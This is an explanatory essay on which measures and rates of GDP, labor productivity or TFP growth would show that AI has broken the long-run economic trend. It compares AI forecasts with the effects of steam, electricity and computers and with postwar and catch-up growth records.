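# What rate of productivity or GDP growth would show that AI has broken the economic trend?

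## What do GDP, labor productivity and total factor productivity measure?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what a country produces. Frontier economies are countries that already use the best available technology, so they cannot grow by copying richer ones. Their output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for more than a century, which doubles it about every 35 years. Steam, electricity and computers each transformed whole industries, but none permanently changed the long-run growth rate.

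Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to annual growth start at a few tenths of a percentage point. (Growth that goes from 2 to 3 percent has risen by one percentage point.) The highest forecasts are of "explosive growth", usually defined as 20 to 30 percent a year or more, which would double output in less than four years. The old trend would break somewhere between these two. The exact point depends first on which growth rate is used, because total output, output per hour and total factor productivity can grow at rates different enough to change the conclusion.

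### Output and output per hour

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. It includes only final goods and services so that nothing is counted twice. If a bakery buys a dollar's worth of flour and sells the bread for four dollars, GDP includes the four dollars for the bread and does not count the flour again. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, gives an equivalent definition in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*: the value of everything that industry and government produce, less the value of what they use up in producing it. Economists call this difference value added.

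GDP in current dollars can rise simply because prices have risen. To compare output in different periods, statisticians calculate real GDP by dividing spending by a price index called the deflator. In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent in real terms, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Inflation accounted for the difference of a little under two points.

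Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The official US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which defines its terms in the handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. It counts the hours of employees, the self-employed and people who work unpaid in a family business, including coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid vacations.

The headline productivity series covers only the nonfarm business sector, which is narrower than GDP. It leaves out general government, private households and nonprofits that serve households. Most of what public schools and tax offices produce isn't sold, so statisticians estimate their output in the national accounts mainly from what their staff earn. Output measured this way almost automatically follows labor input, so it shows little or no productivity growth. If a tax office used AI to handle twice as many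 cases with the same staff, GDP would barely change, and the headline productivity figure would not include the gain.

### Total factor productivity and growth accounting

People can produce more per hour because they have found better ways of working or because they have more equipment, software and buildings to work with. Economists call an increase in capital per hour worked "capital deepening". Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the gains from better ways of working. TFP growth is the part of output growth left over after accounting for growth in labor and capital.

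The method goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. Solow wrote output as *Q* = *A* × *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *A* is the level of technology, which scales up whatever the inputs produce. In terms of growth rates this becomes:

TFP growth = output growth − *s* × capital growth − (1 − *s*) × labor growth

Here *s* is capital's share of income, the fraction that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so that each input earns what an additional unit of it would add to output. It also assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, which makes the two weights sum to one.

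The Bureau of Labor Statistics then divides labor growth into growth in hours and growth in labor quality (its own term is "labor composition"), which rises when the workforce shifts toward people whose education and experience earn them higher pay. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides and rearranging gives the growth-accounting identity:

labor productivity growth = *s* × growth of capital per hour + (1 − *s*) × growth of labor quality + TFP growth

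Suppose capital's share is 0.4, and hours and labor quality do not change. Firms build data centers until capital per hour is 5 percent higher than a year earlier, and output per hour rises by 2 percent. In the identity, capital accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points of that rise, so TFP growth is zero. Labor productivity has grown at its usual long-run pace even though methods have not improved. The table compares this case with one in which all the growth comes from better methods, and with the actual figures for US private nonfarm business from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

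| Percent or percentage points | Investment only | Better methods only | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of capital per hour | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Contribution of capital per hour | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Contribution of labor quality | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TFP growth | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Labor productivity growth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

(The last column does not quite add up because of rounding.)

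Investment alone cannot sustain fast growth for long. In the same example, capital per hour would have to grow by 10 percent a year to raise labor productivity by 4 percent a year. After seven years, capital per hour would have nearly doubled while output per hour had risen by about a third, and the country would have to invest a growing share of its output to maintain that pace. Economists therefore tend to treat TFP as the better guide to whether growth will last.

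In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster found that US labor productivity had grown faster than TFP in recent years, amid a surge of business investment in AI and data centers. They took this as a sign that workers had better tools but that wider efficiency gains had not yet come.

GDP and labor productivity matter to the question as well as TFP, because TFP is a residual. It captures whatever growth in output the measured inputs don't explain, including new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from weaker firms to stronger ones. TFP also depends on an estimate of capital, which is hard to make. Most firms own the capital they use, so there is no market price for a year's use of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to estimate the stock of capital from past investment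 and assumed service lives, and then calculate what it would cost to rent.

Measured capital also includes software and research. When a company buys an AI system, the system counts as capital, and growth accounting attributes the part of the gain that matches the system's cost to capital deepening. Only the rest counts as TFP growth. AI could therefore raise output per hour considerably while raising TFP much less, and this would not mean that the technology had failed.

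Over short periods, TFP can also rise just because demand is strong. Firms run their machines for longer and people work harder, so output rises with no change in the inputs that statisticians count. *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) describes a series that removes an estimate of this effect. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1 percent while utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

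### Why a threshold for GDP differs from one for productivity

GDP growth is approximately the growth of hours worked plus the growth of output per hour. If a country's population grows by 1 percent a year, its GDP will normally grow by about 1 percent a year even if output per hour stays the same. Dividing GDP by population removes most of this effect, which is why the century-long 2 percent figure is stated per person. But output per person can still rise just because people work more hours.

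Output growth is the sum of growth in hours worked and growth in labor productivity, which can move in opposite directions for years. In US private nonfarm business, output growth slowed from 4.0 percent a year in 1990–2000 to 2.8 percent in 2000–2007, even though labor productivity growth rose from 2.2 percent a year to 2.7, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output slowed because growth in hours fell from 1.7 percent a year to 0.1.

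Estimates of potential GDP, the most an economy can sustainably produce, provide a starker example. In the Federal Reserve's data, US potential GDP grew by 3.3 percent in 1972, with only 0.6 percentage points coming from productivity. The rest came from employment growth, as a large generation reached working age and more women took jobs. By 2026 the labor force had almost stopped growing, mainly because population growth had fallen sharply. Potential GDP growth was just under 1.5 percent, and nearly all of it came from productivity. Murray and Vidangos (2026) point out in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, the note that these data accompany, that with a flat labor force any growth in potential GDP has to come from productivity.

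The same GDP growth rate implies different productivity growth in different decades, depending on how fast hours worked are growing. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), puts average US real GDP growth since 1947 at 3.1 percent a year. Labor productivity in nonfarm business has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year over the same period, and growth in hours accounts for most of the gap. If hours now stay flat, GDP growth of 3.1 percent would be evidence of something unusual, because it would require productivity growth of 3.1 percent, almost a percentage point above the long-run average. Business-sector productivity would have to grow somewhat faster still, since GDP also includes government and nonprofit activities, where measured productivity hardly grows.

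The baseline for GDP growth has fallen accordingly. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects potential GDP growth of 2.1 percent a year through 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

Labor productivity alone can also mislead. If firms used AI to make the same output with fewer people, and those people found no other work, output per hour would jump while GDP stayed the same. Whether that would break the economic trend is partly a matter of definition, but it would count as a break under a threshold based only on output per hour.

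### Annualized, yearly and multi-year rates

News reports often quote growth "at an annual rate". The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes most quarterly changes in this form, which shows the growth a full year would bring if all four quarters matched the latest one. The formula compounds the quarter's growth four times:

annualized rate = ((this quarter ÷ last quarter)⁴ − 1) × 100

In the agency's example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 1.0 percent, or 4.0 percent annualized. Annualizing makes quarterly growth comparable with yearly growth, but it also multiplies the effect of anything unusual in a single quarter, such as a strike or a sampling error, by about four.

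Annualized quarterly growth can mislead, as it did in the third quarter of 2026. US labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9 percent that quarter, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour was about 1.2 percent higher than in the previous quarter and 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. If productivity had not grown at all in the three preceding quarters, the annualized rate would still have been 4.9 percent, but growth over the year would have been about 1.2 percent.

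In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had already given the same preliminary figure, an annualized 4.9 percent, for labor productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025, when productivity had grown 1.9 percent from a year earlier. Two quarters later the annualized rate had fallen to 0.3 percent (Quartz, 2026).

The most extreme case came in the third quarter of 2020, when real GDP grew at an explosive annualized rate of 33 percent because the economy was recovering from the pandemic collapse of the previous quarter. GDP was still 2.8 percent below its level of a year earlier, according to EconoFact's *Is there a single value of GDP growth* (2021).

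Comparing a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year avoids most of this, and "year-on-year" growth usually means that comparison. But the phrase can also mean growth from one year's average level to the next, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis warns that readers may confuse the two. If output is flat throughout one year and then grows by 1 percent in every quarter of the next, growth in the second year is 4.1 percent from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, but only 2.5 percent between the yearly averages, because the early quarters of the second year hold its average down. An acceleration would therefore take longer to show fully in the yearly averages.

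For longer periods, the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a version of the compound-interest formula to find the constant yearly rate that leads from the first level to the last. A single quarter has little effect on this average. US labor productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, and the final quarter's 4.9 percent rate raised that average by only about a tenth of a point. However, the result depends only on the two end points, so an average that starts in a slump makes growth in the following years look stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics deals with this by comparing whole business cycles. On that basis, the 2.3 percent rate compares with 1.5 percent for the cycle from 2007 to 2019.

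Growth of 3 percent a year is ordinary for postwar US GDP but well above average for output per hour, so a test of whether AI has broken the trend must specify a measure as well as a rate. It must also specify how long the growth has to last, because output per hour can grow at 4.9 percent in one quarter and 0.3 percent two quarters later. Even then, the statistics might not show a break, because real output depends on a price index, TFP depends on an estimate of the capital stock, and the agencies revise their figures as better data come in.

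## How much did earlier technologies speed up growth?

US growth has sped up and slowed down before without leaving its long-run path. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) reports that output per hour has risen by about 2¼ percent a year since 1889. During that time it grew by close to 3 percent a year for a quarter of a century, then by about 1.5 percent a year for two decades. A break in the trend has to be larger or longer than these swings, and larger than the most that steam, electricity or computers added to growth.

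### Steam, electricity and computers

To estimate how much one technology added to growth, economists apply growth accounting to that technology alone and add two amounts. The first is growth in the amount of new equipment per hour worked, multiplied by the share of national income that the equipment's owners earn from it. The second is TFP growth in the industry that supplies the equipment, multiplied by that industry's output as a share of the economy's output.

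Any new technology starts with a small share of income, so even very fast improvement in it barely affects total growth at first. In the early 1990s the US stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 percent of income. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculated that the use of hardware therefore added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth (0.17 × 1.4).

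*Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) compares such estimates for three general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that spread across most industries and prompt further inventions.

| Contribution to yearly labor productivity growth, percentage points | Capital deepening | TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1870 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
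| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, US, 1919–1929 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| The same, with spillovers | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Electricity, US, 1929–1941 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Information technology, US, 1974–1995 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Information technology, US, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Information technology, US, 2004–2012 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

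James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, Britain still got no more power from steam than from water, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock, according to Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Watt's low-pressure engines burned more than twice as much coal per horsepower as the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century, so water wheels remained cheaper in many places. Crafts estimates that steam, including railways, contributed most in 1850–1870, when it added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth.

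Electricity's estimated contribution to growth in output per hour depends heavily on whether economists count spillovers, which are gains to a technology's users beyond what they paid for it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange factories more freely and use lighter, single-story buildings. Counting an estimate of those gains raises electricity's contribution in the 1920s from 0.14 to 0.37 percentage points. Even the higher figure is only about a sixth of that decade's growth in output per hour.

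The effect looked far larger in factories than in the whole economy. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a paper from the German development bank KfW, reports that productivity growth in US factories rose from under 1 percent a year in 1890–1910 to more than 5 percent in the 1920s. Across the economy, growth in output per hour rose only from about 1.9 percent in the 1910s to 2.4 percent in the 1920s.

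Information technology added about four times as much to growth at its peak as either steam or electricity. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality more fully than anyone can for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points. Most of the gap reflects how quickly computer prices fell. The yearly cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell by about 2 percent a year between 1830 and 1910, while computer prices fell by 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1998 (Jorgenson and Stiroh 2000, *Raising the Speed Limit*).

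IT's contribution to growth is different from the amount by which it raised the growth rate. US labor productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of that increase to IT, with nearly half a point coming from its use across the economy and a quarter of a point from more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Jorgenson and Stiroh, using a broader measure of output, also found a large role for IT but little evidence of spillovers. Industries that bought a lot of computers, such as finance, still had slow measured productivity growth.

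With data for the whole of 1995–2004, Byrne and colleagues found a larger acceleration of 1.5 points and attributed about half of it to IT. Most of the rest came from faster TFP growth in industries that do not make IT. Some of that may have been a delayed benefit from computers, but growth accounting can't confirm this because it shows where TFP grew, not why. It also doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology, because firms would have invested in something else.

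The lag from invention to effect shortened with each technology. Crafts put it at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt's engine, and about 40 years for electricity, counting from the first commercial generating stations. For computers, the lag depends on what counts as an effect. Bales counts from 1973 to the boom that began in 1995, just over 20 years. But IT was already adding 0.77 percentage points a year to growth before 1995, twice steam's peak contribution. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and Woltjer think this should not have puzzled anyone, since the contribution of computers was already remarkable by historical standards.

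Between 1974 and 1995, IT accounted for about half of US productivity growth, but total growth was slow because the rest of the economy contributed so little. AI could likewise become a major source of growth without raising the growth rate.

### The postwar American record

Economists divide the US record since the Second World War into growth regimes, periods when the underlying growth rate stays at one level. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, output per hour in nonfarm business grew by close to 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3 percent from 1996 until at least 2006. With later data, Byrne and colleagues placed the end of the fast period in 2004, and put growth at 3.06 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.56 percent from 2004 to 2012. The slow pace continued through the 2010s. Economists took years to recognize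 the changes of 1973 and 1995, though both are obvious in hindsight.

Growth doubled in the mid-1990s, temporarily returning to its pace of the 1950s and 1960s, and halved again about nine years later. The rise of 1.5 percentage points was large enough for "new economy" enthusiasts to expect permanently faster growth.

TFP growth followed a similar path, averaging about 2 percent a year in 1948–1960 and 2.2 percent in 1960–1973, then falling to 0.5 percent in 1973–1989, according to Crafts and Woltjer. No single invention explains the decades of fast growth. Even in 1899–1941, the sectors built around electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment together accounted for only 0.49 of the 1.29 percentage points of yearly TFP growth.

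US national income grew 3.89 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, faster than output per hour, according to estimates by the economist Edward Denison quoted in Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*. But 1.46 percentage points of that came from more and better-educated labor. Output per hour averaged growth of less than 3.5 percent a year in every US period in Crafts and Woltjer's tables, which go back to 1890.

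### Why catch-up growth is a poor precedent

Some countries have grown much faster than that for decades. Output per hour rose by 7.1 percent a year in Japan between 1950 and 1974, increasing about fivefold, and by 6.7 percent a year in Italy. Between 1960 and 1990, it rose by 6.1 percent a year in Taiwan and 4.9 percent in South Korea. According to official statistics, China's total output grew by nearly 10 percent a year for about three decades after its reforms began in 1978, although part of that growth came from a growing workforce.

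All of these countries started far behind the frontier, and much of their growth came from sources that a frontier economy has largely used up:

- **Existing technology.** They could buy or copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed and tested. In postwar Europe, the countries with the lowest incomes tended to grow fastest.
- **Workers leaving farms.** Moving people from low-productivity farming into industry and services added 1.4 points a year to growth in Italy, 1.2 in Spain and 0.9 in West Germany, by one estimate that Crafts and Woltjer cite. In the United States, farming is now only a couple of percent of GDP.
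- **Rapid investment.** More than half of South Korea's growth in output per hour came from capital deepening, as the country built up equipment it had lacked.

Growth slowed as the gap closed. Japan's rate halved to 3.5 percent in 1974–1990, and the French and West German rates also fell sharply. AI would have to raise growth at the frontier by creating methods that no country yet has, and Japan's experience provides little evidence of how fast that can happen. It is better evidence of how quickly a society can install new equipment and move people between jobs. Japan and Italy did both while growing 6 to 7 percent a year for over 20 years, so disruption alone need not hold growth down to 2 percent.

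### The very long view

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI came to replace human labor in most kinds of work, the closest analogues would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. In that case, computers and electricity might be the wrong comparison.

The Industrial Revolution permanently changed the growth rate, but slowly. British labor productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800, 0.3 percent in 1800–1830 and 1.1 percent in 1830–1860. Sustained growth of around 2 percent a year per person in the leading economies came later still. Even with perfect statistics, someone looking for a break in 1830 would have seen very little. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that a new method of invention mattered most, rather than any rapid rise in productivity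 at the time.

Working from imperfect statistics, historians have substantially lowered their estimates of British growth in 1800–1830, and what once looked like a sudden takeoff now looks like a gradual acceleration. Early work put GDP growth at 2.7 percent a year. Revisions lowered this first to 1.9 percent and then to 1.6 percent, mainly because the early estimates used an unsuitable price index and gave too much weight to the fast-growing cotton industry. The estimate of TFP growth fell even further, from 1.45 percent to 0.37 percent.

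There is less evidence for earlier centuries, but simple arithmetic shows that growth must have been close to zero. The economist Benjamin Jones notes that US income per person is now about 100 times the minimum people need to survive. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. If incomes had always grown at that rate, Americans in the 1790s would have been on the edge of starvation, and incomes in earlier centuries would have been too low to survive on.

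The economist Robin Hanson describes world history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. In his account, the world economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. The first transition sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and the second by a factor of nearly 70. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

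AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of gross world product, the total output of all countries, for sudden accelerations. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify, because growth had already been increasing. Most of the estimates come from a single dataset, and records for the earliest period are so sparse that the dates of doublings are partly guesswork.

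The quality of the early data affects whether explosive growth has any precedent. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, had some precedent. Jones, who reviewed the report, objected to using ratios. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning growth of 300 percent would also have a precedent. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference between the old rate and the new one is about 3 percentage points whichever early figure is right. Jones concluded that history contains a precedent for adding about 3 points to the growth rate, but not for a jump to 30 percent.

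Davidson accepted that the ratio depends on the early figure and said he now put less weight on the argument. He suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which would rule out arbitrarily low starting points. He also imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3 percent a year. The one who used Jones's reasoning would have noted that growth had risen by only 0.3 points in the past and wrongly doubted that it could reach 3 percent.

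Jones is more convincing about what the record contains, because the ratios depend on its least reliable numbers. Davidson's example shows that something without precedent can still be possible. Even Jones's 3 points overstate the precedent for a sudden break, because they refer to total output, which includes population growth. Growth in output per person in frontier economies has risen by only about 2 points, and that took a century or more. If AI added 3 points to growth within a decade, the change would have a rough precedent in size but not in speed.

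### Ordinary, rare and unprecedented rates

The table sorts growth rates of output per hour in a frontier economy by how long they last. The cutoffs are judgment calls. The precedents are averages over whole periods, so growth may have been faster for a few years within them.

| Growth of output per hour | Held for | Nearest precedent | For a frontier economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 percent | Any period | US, most of the time since 1889 | Ordinary |
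| About 4 percent | One year | US, 1992, after a recession | Ordinary in a recovery |
| About 3 percent | Ten years | US, 1995–2004 | Uncommon |
| About 3 percent | 25 years | US, 1948–1973 | Rare |
| 4 percent or more | Ten years | Japan, Italy, Taiwan and South Korea, while catching up | Without precedent |
| 30 percent | Several years | None at the frontier or for the world | Without precedent |

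The historical maximum is lower for total factor productivity (TFP). Growth of about 2 percent a year for 25 years would match the best US record, and 3 percent a year for a decade would exceed every period in Crafts and Woltjer's US figures.

Labor productivity growth of about 3 percent a year would have to last well over a decade to differ from the IT boom, and more than 25 years to outlast the postwar boom. Ten years of growth at 4 percent would be enough to distinguish it from both.

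## How fast would growth be if AI were an ordinary general-purpose technology?

Showing that AI has broken the trend requires a forecast of how fast the economy would have grown if it hadn't. That forecast should be higher than the old 2 percent, because most economists expect AI to add something to growth, as earlier technologies did. Their estimates of that addition over the coming decade range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to almost two points. Most of the estimates come from the same short formula with different inputs.

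### From tasks to total factor productivity

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. To apply it to AI, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email or checking an invoice.

Suppose that one group of tasks accounts for 10 percent of the cost of everything the economy produces, and that AI makes those tasks 20 percent cheaper. Producing the same goods and services then takes 2 percent fewer resources (0.10 × 0.20). If firms use the freed resources to produce more, output rises by about 2 percent with no increase in labor or capital, which is a 2 percent rise in TFP. In general:

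TFP gain ≈ share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The affected share is the share of work that AI could do, multiplied by the fraction of that work that firms could profitably hand over to it. The cost saving is the saving on labor, multiplied by labor's share of the cost of the tasks.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could do tasks worth about 20 percent of the economy, and that firms would profitably hand over 23 percent of those within ten years. That makes 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments with writing and customer service suggested a labor saving of about 27 percent. Since labor accounts for a little over half of the cost, the total saving is about 15 percent:

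0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

Total factor productivity would be 0.7 percent higher after ten years, which adds 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. That is about a tenth of what information technology contributed to the acceleration in US productivity after 1995.

The effect on labor productivity is somewhat larger than the effect on TFP, because higher TFP makes new equipment more profitable and so firms invest more. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the growth-accounting identity implies that labor productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labor's share of income. With a labor share of 0.6, Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP growth become about 0.12 points of labor productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) survey forecasts of labor productivity growth, and list Acemoglu's at 0.1 points and the higher estimates at about 1 point. Some of the apparent disagreement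 between forecasts arises because some report TFP growth and others report labor productivity growth.

### Why other estimates are several times larger

The clearest example of how much the inputs matter is *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper used Acemoglu's formula and the same ratings of which tasks AI could do, but found that 40 percent of the economy was exposed, compared with Acemoglu's 20 percent. Acemoglu had left out tasks in which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work. Arnon included them and gave more weight to tasks AI could do almost entirely.

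Arnon kept the assumption that firms would hand over 23 percent of exposed tasks to AI, which means AI would affect just under 10 percent of GDP. He expects the affected share of GDP to reach about 15 percent over two decades, while the labor savings rise from 25 to 40 percent.

Economists at the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They assumed a cost saving of about 30 percent, so their range implies that AI would affect 8 to 20 percent of the economy within a decade.

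Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into the formula and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of about 0.7. A gain of that size would require, for example, a 28 percent saving in a quarter of the economy. A second method, which assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as past technological revolutions did, gave them 0.8 to 1.3 points.

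The economist Tom Cunningham collected many of these forecasts in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). One of the highest, by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, assumes that AI would make workers 30 percent more productive in the 60 percent of the economy that consists of mental work. Multiplying the two gives an overall gain of 18 percent.

| Estimate | Share of economy affected | Average saving | Total gain | Points a year over ten years |
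|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | Just under 10% | About 14% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| OECD, low | 8% | 30% | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| OECD, high | 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Baily and coauthors | 60% | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |

(Arnon's total differs slightly from the product of the first two columns because his inputs grow over time and adoption takes years.)

Forecasts differ mostly because they assume AI will affect different shares of the economy's tasks. Even if AI did the 4.6 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate for free, the economy would save 4.6 percent of its resources, which would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth for ten years. Much higher forecasts depend on AI taking over a much larger share of the economy's work.

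That makes the 23 percent figure important, and it is probably the weakest input. Both Acemoglu and Arnon took it from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, who examined where computer vision would cost less than the workers it replaced. Language models are cheaper to adapt to a new task than the vision systems in that study, so the true fraction could be much higher. If firms handed all of Arnon's exposed 40 percent to AI within ten years, at a saving of 30 percent, TFP would grow about 1.1 points a year faster. With the extra investment, labor productivity would grow nearly 2 points faster, for a total of close to 4 percent a year. Growth at that rate would require unusually fast adoption, but it would not require AI to invent anything.

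The evidence on savings is also dated. Arnon's average comes from studies of tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, in which the gains ranged from about 10 to 55 percent. Later systems can do more, but a larger saving on one task doesn't carry over fully to the economy. As some tasks become cheap, the remaining ones make up more of total costs, and further savings on the cheap ones matter less. The formula leaves out this shift, which economists call a Baumol effect, because it uses today's cost shares. That is reasonable for gains of 1 or 2 percent but less so for 18 percent.

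### A higher level or a higher growth rate?

The formula gives a single gain in the level of output. Dividing that gain by ten years makes it look like a growth rate, but the extra growth stops once firms have finished adopting the technology, and output stays at its higher level. Arnon shows this most clearly because he adds a timeline for adoption based on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. In his projection, AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027 and peaks at 0.2 in 2032, then falls to less than 0.04. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI.

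Growth would stay faster only if AI sped up the discovery of new methods and products. Acemoglu's calculation leaves this out, which is the main complaint in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. The essay argues that even a modest change, in which researchers in more fields came to rely on computing power, could double productivity growth. Arnon says his own estimate also omits the effects on innovation and new products, and notes that the effect on innovation could be positive or negative.

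Baily and his coauthors included a version of the feedback in which AI speeds up research. In their most optimistic scenario, the 18 percent gain arrives over ten years and AI also permanently raises the growth rate by one percentage point. Output nearly doubles in 20 years, which is a little under 3.5 percent growth a year. So a forecast can include faster research and still stay within the range of postwar US growth. The models that predict explosive growth assume much stronger feedback, in which AI takes over most of both research and production.

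### Revisions in 2026

Estimates published in 2026 are mostly slightly higher. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, by three of the OECD economists (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), projects gains for 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The top of their 2024 range was 0.6. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

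The forecast also varies by country because each has a different mix of industries. An OECD study of the G7 estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan (SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*). Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London found a similar gap using past investment in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate is as much as 1 point a year for the United States and 0.3 for Europe (MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*).

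The highest recent figures from the task formula use records of what people do with AI. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. That estimate is based on Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people give to Claude. People who already use Claude have presumably chosen the tasks where it helps most, so I expect these records to overstate the saving on an average task.

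In its February 2026 outlook, the official US baseline, the Congressional Budget Office projects that AI will make total factor productivity grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Economists at Yale have modeled a more optimistic case, in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the last decade (Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026)).

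In September 2025, Penn Wharton estimated a 1.5 percent gain from AI by 2035. Its director, Kent Smetters, says in the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that this estimate is for the type of AI that is already widespread. Better systems could therefore produce a larger gain without proving the method wrong.

### What economists expect from much better AI

All of these estimates combine a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how those abilities will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours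 on average.

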